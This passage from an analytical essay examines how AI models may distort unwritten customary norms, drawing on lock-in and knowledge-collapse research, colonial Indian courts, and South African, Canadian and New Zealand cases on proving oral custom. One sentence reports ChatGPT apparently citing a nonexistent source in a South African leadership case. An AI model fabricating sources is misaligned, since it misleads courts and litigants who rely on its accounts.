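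The result changes more if people start copying the model. The table assumes that the rest of human writing stays evenly split, and it caps the model's rate of stating the codified version at 100%.

| Human writing | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None copies the model | 50% | 58% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| A quarter copies the model | 50% | 61% | 69% | 76% | 78% |
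| All copies the model | 50% | 70% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

If developers later fix the model so that it no longer exaggerates, the codified share drifts back to 50% in the first two rows, because some people still write from their own knowledge. In the last row it stays at 100%, because nobody writes any other version. Recovering from a distorted model is much easier while people still have a separate source for the norm. That source need not be written. The elders could go on deciding custody as before even if every new page about them were wrong.

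Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a more formal account of people and AI following each other. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate a fixed quantity. The people gather their own evidence and also consult the AI, which learns from their beliefs. They don't realise that its answer already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the group becomes confident of a false value when:

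**(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1**

With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust are above 0.1, where 1 means considering the other's belief as reliable as one's own. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a chatbot with millions of users may not meet this condition.

The people in this version never talk to each other, unlike a family negotiating a marriage. But adding conversation would not prevent lock-in. The researchers' general theorem covers any network, so 21 villagers who each trusted the other 20 at 0.1 would also lock in, without any AI (20 × 0.1 = 2). An AI system could connect thousands of villages that used to make their mistakes separately.

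A norm also differs from the fixed quantity in the model because it changes when a whole village starts to treat another version as binding. The villagers are then right that the new version is their rule, even if they were wrong about the old one.

### Has knowledge begun to collapse?

The AI researcher Andrew Peterson defines "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which quotes his definition, notes that more uniform answers are not bad in themselves, since some of the variety they replace is inaccurate or toxic. The related term "model collapse" usually refers to models getting worse when they train on other models' output. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the research. They conclude that some predictions about it rest on unrealistic conditions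 and that developers can readily avoid several of the best-known scenarios.

Avoiding model collapse might not protect a minority account of a custom. In the invented example, the model could write fluently and do well on general tests but still give the codified rule 95% of the time.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers are narrowing. They asked 27 models to write about 155 topics in many different ways, split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would give the same spread. This score rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 2,621, but a simple web search scored 3,110, or 18.7% more.

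Giving the models web pages as input made their answers more diverse. This is consistent with Druck and Smith, whose models were increasingly given articles the models had written. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate the web pages.

The study's results on local knowledge are less reassuring. For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims, made in English, with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims represented the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. The researchers used only well-documented topics, each with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which would have excluded a rule that only the elders of one district can explain.

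Having several models might help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that models with different data or objectives can together preserve more variety, although they can still degenerate if trained on their collective output. Three companies' models would add little variety to accounts of a Kgatla custody rule if all three had learned it mainly from Schapera's handbook.

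### Claims that fit the recognised version

People have good reason to describe their customs in a form that officials will accept. In 1998 an Australian judge rejected the Yorta Yorta people's native title claim. He treated the writings of Edward Curr, a settler who had grazed sheep in the area in the 1840s, as the most credible source on their traditional laws, and gave the claimants' oral testimony less weight. The High Court dismissed their appeal in 2002. After this case, another group's lawyers would be wise to look for old books that support their clients and to worry about testimony that contradicts them.

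A chatbot could add to this pressure. A claimant who asks it to help with her statement may get back the handbook's version of her custom in confident legal English. If an official then asks another chatbot whether the statement is accurate, it may say yes because both models were trained on the same handbook. Her aunt's account, with its exceptions and family history, would then seem unreliable by comparison.

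The idea that a model's version can displace the practice it describes is so far conjecture. Sherbert, the Algonquin scholar quoted by Axios, says that AI answers increasingly shape how people understand their own culture and what they consider legitimate. This is a serious concern from someone who studies the subject, but the article includes no measurements of it. To test it, researchers could compare statements people made with and without a chatbot's help, and ask those people's relatives which statements they recognise.

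### Colonial courts and chatbots compared

| | Courts in British India | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source selection | Officials chose a few texts and commissioned digests | Availability, filters and repetition favour some texts, mostly without anyone considering the custom |
| Intermediaries | Pandits and translators, then judges using reported cases | Developers, raters and the writers of web pages |
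| Enforcement | Could transfer land or refuse to recognise an adoption | None of their own |
| Testimony | Could question both sides, but set a high standard for proving custom | Usually hear one user's account and cannot question the relatives |
| Reach | Mainly people who went to court, often over property | Anyone with a phone and a language the model handles, including in private decisions |
| Revisability | Precedents were public but hard to undo | Developers can replace a model quickly, but most answers are private |

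The parallel is closest for the choice of sources, since in both cases people far from a community depend on whatever someone has written about it. But Halhed's Code often gave only one answer, while a training corpus can contain a handbook, an anthropologist's case notes and a daughter-in-law's complaints. A model may be able to describe how such sources disagree if someone asks. However, a chatbot has no equivalent of the pandits, who brought some local custom into their opinions, unless its developers involve people who know the community.

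In some ways, chatbots handle accounts of custom better than the courts did. A woman can explain that in her family the aunts decide, and a chatbot can use that information without requiring proof that the custom is ancient and invariable. But a Tswana chief would have heard her and her brother argue in front of each other. With a chatbot, her brother can give a different account the same evening and get the opposite advice, and both may then go to the family meeting more certain that custom is on their side.

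The analogy is weakest on enforcement. A Madras family that lost its land under the *Mitakshara* had to obey the judgment, whereas anyone can ignore a chatbot. The chatbot's influence depends on people believing it or on an institution with power adopting its answer.

Chatbots can, however, influence decisions that colonial courts never saw. Most kinship disputes stayed with the caste councils, and many quarrels must have ended at home before a council heard them. A chatbot can advise a husband before he speaks to his wife. Each answer matters far less than a court judgment, but chatbots can give vastly more of them, and their answers may affect who makes a claim at all.

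Developers can also correct a model much faster than the courts corrected Colebrooke's schools of Hindu law, which lasted until 1956. But they first need to know about the mistake. Nelson could attack the *Mitakshara* and the judgments based on it because they were in print. A wrong answer about a widow's field may exist only on her phone, and the elders who could correct it may never hear of it.

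The history of British India is therefore good evidence that a narrow choice of texts can misrepresent a people's norms. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots will displace those norms, because the courts could enforce their version. The comparison would be much closer if a land office or customary court relied on a model's account of custom. The people affected could then no longer ignore a wrong answer and would have to prove that their own practice was different.

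## Ways to consult oral practice, and what they cost

South African courts often have to find out what an unwritten custom requires. A 1988 act lets them take judicial notice of customary law, accepting a rule without evidence, if they can ascertain it "readily and with sufficient certainty". Rautenbach (2017), in *Oral Law in Litigation in South Africa*, argues that only official customary law can meet this condition. Anyone who relies on living practice has to prove it through witnesses, such as anthropologists, traditional leaders or members of the community. Courts have treated Schapera's handbook on the Tswana as an authority, so a litigant whose case it supports may only need to cite it.

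Judges have long known that such books have limits. In a 1944 case about Pondo custom, the appeal court described the written material as little more than "records of what someone at some time said the custom was". Some judges have relied on their own experience instead. One rejected a claim that killing a bull at a Zulu festival was cruel, partly because he had often attended the ceremony. He probably knew more about it than most judges, but the parties could not cross-examine him.

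### A chief's daughter and her cousin

The Valoyi are a Tsonga community in Limpopo, in northern South Africa. For five generations the position of hosi, or chief, passed through the male line. When Hosi Fofoza died in 1968, his first wife's only child was a daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana, so his brother Richard succeeded him. In December 1996 the fifteen people at a royal family meeting, including Richard and his son Sidwell, agreed that Shilubana was the rightful chief. They said the new Constitution had made women equal to men. Shilubana had recently entered Parliament and asked her uncle to stay on for the time being.

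In 1997 Richard and Sidwell signed a resolution appointing her, but Richard withdrew his consent in 1999. After he died in 2001, the royal family chose her again, and Sidwell went to court.

*Nwamitwa Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (Farlam 2006) summarises the cousins' sworn statements. Sidwell said that custom barred women from becoming chief. Shilubana denied this, said that there had been women chiefs in Mozambique, where the nation originated, and claimed that her uncle had only been acting chief. When the High Court heard witnesses in person, she conceded that a woman could not have become chief before 1994, and eventually accepted that her uncle had been a full chief. Her case then depended on the custom having changed. Someone who had recorded only her sworn statement would have had a misleading account of Valoyi history, even though she was a senior member of the royal family.

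Sidwell won in the High Court and the Supreme Court of Appeal but lost in the Constitutional Court in 2008. *The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws* (Mmusinyane, 2009) sets out the Constitutional Court's approach. A court should begin with past practice. If there are signs that a community is changing its rule, the court must also look at what the community does now. It then weighs the community's freedom to change against legal certainty, existing rights and the Constitution. The Valoyi authorities were the community's highest body on succession, so if they could not allow a woman to succeed, nobody in the community could. Sidwell had only an expectation of becoming chief, which did not outweigh their decision.

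This approach suits oral norms far better than the Indian courts' demand for long and invariable usage. But the evidence of present practice was largely resolutions by the royal family and councils, which was strong in this case because Sidwell had signed one himself. Few communities pass resolutions about how husbands should treat their wives, so a court hearing an ordinary marriage dispute would have much less evidence.

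The ruling left open who would succeed Shilubana. She had told the court that the royal family had a plan based on an older institution. The nation had married a "candle wife" for her, a woman whose child by a chosen man of the royal family would be Shilubana's heir.

### Nine statements about one marriage

In MM v MN, the Tsonga marriage case, the judges had no resolution to rely on. Modjadji Mayelane said she had married Hlengani Moyana in 1984, and Ms Ngwenyama said she had married him in January 2008. He died in 2009, and each woman disputed the other's marriage. Mayelane argued that Tsonga custom required her consent to a second marriage and that Moyana had never asked for it. Two lower courts decided the case on the marriage statute without examining the custom.

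The Constitutional Court asked the parties about the custom directly. Two organisations that had joined the case, the Commission for Gender Equality and the Rural Women's Movement, wanted to send it back to the High Court because there was too little evidence. The judges wanted to settle the matter and collected sworn statements themselves. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen (2014), in *Sailing Between Scylla and Charybdis*, sort what the nine witnesses said about consent. Their count looks quite different when one separates the people in polygamous marriages from the rest:

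| Witnesses | Wife must consent | Need not consent | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people in polygamous marriages | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Six others: headmen, officials and academics | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All nine | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A researcher who interviewed only the first group would have recorded that custom requires consent, while one who interviewed only the second would probably have recorded the opposite. The groups overlap, because one of the three was also a traditional leader. Some answers are also hard to classify. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen count a headman named Sithole among those who said yes, but he added that a husband could marry anyway or divorce his wife if she kept refusing unreasonably.

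The judges saw "nuance and accommodation" in the statements, though others might have seen contradiction. They found that a husband must inform his first wife, who is expected to agree and help. If she refuses, relatives try to persuade her, and the process may end in divorce. If he doesn't inform her, the second marriage is invalid.

Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen object that the evidence did not support the last finding. One witness, a member of a commission on leadership disputes, said the second marriage would still be valid if the husband's relatives supported it. A headman named Maluleke said a husband should tell his wife "so that she should not be surprised in seeing another wife". This sounds more like a courtesy than a condition of a valid marriage. In a hearing, a lawyer could have asked Maluleke what elders do when a husband says nothing, but the judges had only his written statement.

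South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal used the slower method in a later dispute over the Bapedi kingship, *Thulare v Thulare and Others* (2025). It sent questions about how the Bapedi identify an acting king or queen to the High Court, where both sides could call witnesses and experts.

Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen also suggest that the judges in MM v MN could have given more weight to traditional leaders and experts, who work with these rules. But this would have strengthened the elite bias that already affects spoken accounts. The only woman they identify among the nine witnesses, Mrs Rikhotso, was in a polygamous marriage and said that the wife must consent.

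### The court as author

The judges then changed the rule to require the first wife's consent. Froneman, Khampepe and Skweyiya (2013) say in *MM v MN and Another* that the constitutional requirements of dignity and equality made this necessary. They applied the new rule only to later marriages, to be fair to people who had already married. Ngwenyama still lost, because her husband had not informed Mayelane.

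Ngwenyama's lawyer, Achmed Mayet, told the Mail & Guardian that she and her children would get nothing. He may have been too pessimistic about the children, since the judges accepted that custom would still treat them as legitimate. He also asked who could now prove that someone had informed the first wife in all the older marriages. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen ask why the judges worried about fairness to other second wives but not to Ngwenyama.

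The sharpest criticism is that the judges wrote the custom themselves. Dafel (2013), in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women's Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)*, points out that the judges developed the rule without the parties asking them to and without hearing argument on it. According to a summary by the Constitutional Court of South Africa, a separate minority judgment held that Mayelane's original evidence already proved that custom required consent, which would mean there was nothing to develop. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen think it would have been more honest to admit that the court, and not necessarily custom, had given the first wife her privileged position.

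The majority did at least separate what they thought the custom was from what they changed. The judge in the Swazi custody case, Hlophe v Mahlalela, had merged the two. But people who cite a judgment may keep only its result. *The Factual Matrix*, on the law site Family Laws, describes a later High Court decision that drew heavily on MM v MN. The description appears under a heading about the first wife's consent to customary marriages in general, but Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen read the original order in MM v MN as covering only Tsonga marriages. A model trained on such summaries would learn a broader and more certain rule than any of the nine witnesses had described.

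### Canada and New Zealand

In Delgamuukw v British Columbia, Canadian judges had to decide how much weight to give oral history. Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of land, and elders presented their houses' histories to the trial judge, partly in song. He admitted the histories but gave them little independent weight. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that courts must place oral histories on an equal footing with historical documents, and it ordered a new trial, which never took place. The ruling is less helpful when two spoken accounts conflict, as they did in MM v MN, than when a spoken account conflicts with a written one.

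New Zealand's Supreme Court used a joint statement by experts. Peter Ellis, a childcare worker convicted of abusing children, died in 2019 before the court heard his appeal. Ellis was not Māori, but the judges asked whether tikanga, the Māori body of customs and right ways of acting, had any bearing on whether the appeal should continue. Tikanga experts met and agreed on a statement, which explained, among other things, that a person's mana, or standing, still matters after death. The court let the appeal go ahead and quashed his convictions in 2022.

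A joint statement spares judges from choosing between witnesses whom nobody has questioned. It probably works best for broad principles. The nine Tsonga witnesses might all have agreed that families should talk before a second marriage but disagreed about whether the first wife could prevent the marriage.

### Recording people and transcribing what they say

Developers who want models to learn from oral practice could start with recordings of hearings, family discussions and interviews. Someone has to obtain consent, make the recording, transcribe it, and note who was speaking, when, and on which side of the dispute. Developers can then train models on the transcripts, which show people arguing about a rule.

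Oral practice is hard to transcribe. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that some languages have several competing written forms. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) adds that everyday speech in most Indian languages differs considerably from the formal variety that models mostly learn from. In Kannada, a language of southern India, even the word for money varies by city. It is *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad. Software trained on Bengaluru speech might fail when a Dharwad witness explains what one family paid the other.

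Small transcription errors can also matter. If software gets each word right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will transcribe a 20-word sentence perfectly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Most of the mistakes will be harmless, but a missing "not" or "unless" can reverse a rule.

Even a perfect transcript may leave out what a listener needs to know. Two witnesses in MM v MN said it mattered whether the wife had a good reason to refuse, but neither explained what counted as a good reason. A model might learn this from many recorded cases, though the articulation study suggests that some group judgements are hard to pass on in words.

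The choice of speakers can introduce a new bias. Smart and colleagues report that mobile phones are now nearly everywhere, but that men, city dwellers and people with more education and money are still more likely to use the internet. Collecting voice messages through an app would reach more young people than visiting the headman, but might miss older women.

### Datasets that a community builds

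Members of a community can also write the material themselves. They would choose the questions, describe real or realistic disputes and say how they expect each one to end. Developers could use the results in post-training or to test a model. A few hundred examples could not outweigh the pretraining data, but they might train the model to check for a father's support for his children before it applies the bogadi rule.

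If a dataset allows only one correct answer per question, a majority vote on the nine Tsonga statements would tie. A committee of headmen and academics would settle on "no", and a committee of people in polygamous marriages on "yes". The dataset would be more useful if it kept all nine answers, with each person's reasons and position. A model could then learn that people in these marriages and the officials who advise on them tended to answer differently.

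Smart and colleagues worry that technologists treat language as data and lose sight of the people who use and govern it. They want companies and universities to pass on resources and skills so that communities can do such work on their own terms. Paying a few speakers to fill in a company's spreadsheet would not achieve this.

### Searching an archive that the community keeps

A model can use recordings without being trained on them. In a retrieval system, the community keeps the recordings on its own computers, and a program searches them when someone asks a question. A woman might ask aloud in Kannada what happens to a widow's house. Software turns her question into text, checks which recordings she is allowed to hear, and finds passages on the subject. A language model then summarises the passages and links to the original recordings.

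This approach appears to broadly fit Madva and colleagues' "Culture Sensing" proposal, in which AI would draw on the knowledge of native communities in several media. Their account of Indian grammar also shows why searching is difficult. In Kannada, *mane* means "house" and *maneyinda* means "from the house". A search for *mane* that matches only whole words would miss *maneyinda*.

Errors also accumulate from step to step. Suppose the software understands the question 90% of the time, finds the right passage in 80% of those cases, and then summarises it faithfully 90% of the time. The woman gets a sound answer about 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65). In many of the other cases, the model may fall back on a handbook from its training data. It should tell her that it found nothing, because otherwise she will think the answer came from her own community.

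Retrieval has two advantages over training for norms that people still argue about. If Chief Linchwe had issued his ruling on equal shares of cattle yesterday, the archive could include it today. The archive can also delete a recording if a family regrets sharing it, whereas removing what a model has learned from one recording is much harder.

The community does not keep full control if an outside company's model writes the summaries, because the passages pass through the company's computers. Running a small open model locally would avoid this, but the summaries would probably be worse, as the small Llama model's results on the Yorùbá questions suggest.

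### Naming the source and someone to ask

The cheapest improvement, which needs no new recordings, is for a model's answers to include where its account of a custom comes from, how old it is and who might know better. Using information that is already public, an answer about the Tsonga husband could explain that South African law has required the first wife's consent since the judgment of 30 May 2013, and that witnesses in that case disagreed about the custom. It could also suggest speaking to relatives on both sides and to a legal advice office.

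The model might still cite a source that doesn't exist, as ChatGPT apparently did in the South African leadership case, or give the wrong date. A web page from 2024 may reproduce what Schapera heard in the 1930s, so the useful date is when someone last observed the practice.

Referring people to others can also do harm. The best-known local authorities on the custom may be a widow's brothers-in-law, who are bad people for her to ask if they want her field. A model should suggest at least one person or organisation with no stake in the outcome.

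### Reasons to record and reasons to refuse

If nobody records oral practice, models will keep answering from statutes, judgments and handbooks. But a record of practice can itself end up being used as a handbook, as the official records of custom were in Punjab. Dating the entries and adding new ones regularly reduces this danger, although a busy magistrate may still cite the first entry he finds.

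Recording can also expose people. A hearing about a beating or unpaid bridewealth concerns particular families, and in a small village changing the names hides little. Some communities restrict certain knowledge to elders, to one sex or to people who have been initiated.

*Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) covers the Māori technologist Amber Craig's workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit. Craig worries about who would profit from Māori data, and compares today's data collection with the surveying and taking of Māori land. She expects technology companies to make money from the data and then "sell it back to our own people" as knowledge about their own ancestry. She regards information as a living taonga, or treasure, that people look after but don't own. She proposes data sovereignty, meaning that Māori decide where their data is kept and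 how others use it. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, people are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

International bodies have adopted some of this language. On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab held a meeting in New York with Indigenous leaders, researchers and companies. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), they discussed "data commons", arrangements that let communities set the conditions for access to their linguistic and cultural data. A related six-month programme will train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led initiatives. AIthropology Lab notes that none of this is binding, that communities have less money and technical capacity than the companies they deal with, and that one of the hosts was a technology company. Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, wants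 Indigenous peoples to have real authority over AI systems that use their knowledge. Without the power to refuse, such authority amounts to little more than consultation.

Refusal works well for knowledge that has never been written down. If a community keeps a ceremony to itself, a model has nothing to learn it from. Refusal works much less well for a norm that already has an official version. If every Tsonga family refused to be recorded, MM v MN would still be in the training data, and chatbots would still answer from it. A community could refuse to share recordings and still publish a short notice saying that the written rule is incomplete and whom to ask. The notice would reveal little, and chatbots that search the web might find it.

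Many people also want tools that work in their own language. Madva and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 900 million Indian-language internet users in 2025, and argue that they need technology that gives them information in the language they speak. Software that was never trained on speech like hers badly serves an elderly woman who speaks only Dharwad Kannada and can't read. Smart and colleagues, who include researchers in Namibia and Nigeria, also see benefits for communication and for keeping languages alive, as long as communities take an active part.

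A community can develop speech tools and still control its recordings. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, held a competition that gathered about 300 hours of recorded Māori speech in ten days. It built its own speech recognition software and kept control of the recordings. Other communities could not easily do the same, because Māori is an official language with broadcasters, public funding and an established spelling. Speakers of a small unwritten language may have to choose between an outside company's tool and no tool.

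### When members disagree

Community control puts a particular person or body in charge, and that choice affects everyone else. In the Valoyi case, the royal family supported a woman. Zoutnet's *Vhavenda princess case is set to break traditional stereotypes* (2024) describes a Venda succession case in which a woman's lawyers asked the court to rule that she was the best candidate, because they considered the royal family compromised and unable to decide. If that family had controlled an archive of Venda custom, it could have chosen whose accounts to include and whether her lawyers could hear them.

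A council's refusal can be just as one-sided. If headmen forbid recording, the handbooks still contain the rules that earlier headmen gave to anthropologists, without the complaints of women who live under those rules. But leaving the decision to individuals means that a grandson with a phone could upload a story his grandmother meant only for the family.

A possible compromise is for a council to decide about ceremonies and other shared knowledge, and for each person to decide about her own life. A woman could then describe how she lost her house in a divorce without asking the headman. The story also concerns her former husband, so the archive might leave out his name or let him add his own account. Some cases will be hard, since "how my in-laws treat widows" describes both her experience and their custom.

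The design of each tool also affects who is heard. Recordings of Tswana hearings would still favour senior men's statements of the rules. Separate interviews with women and younger people would help, especially if the interviewer is not related to the headman. Suppose 70 of 100 members give one answer and 30, mostly young women, give another. A dataset that keeps only the majority's answer omits the answer those 30 gave. An archive can keep both answers and attach dated objections to an official statement, so that a listener can tell whether the minority is growing.

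Younger people might gain most from having the accounts dated. The Constitutional Court's approach in Shilubana gives them a way to argue that a custom has changed, but they need evidence that others now treat the new practice as binding. Recent accounts from several families would be better evidence than one person's word. But giving such an account may be risky. If a village has only one second wife, everyone there will know which account is hers, even if the archive leaves out her name.
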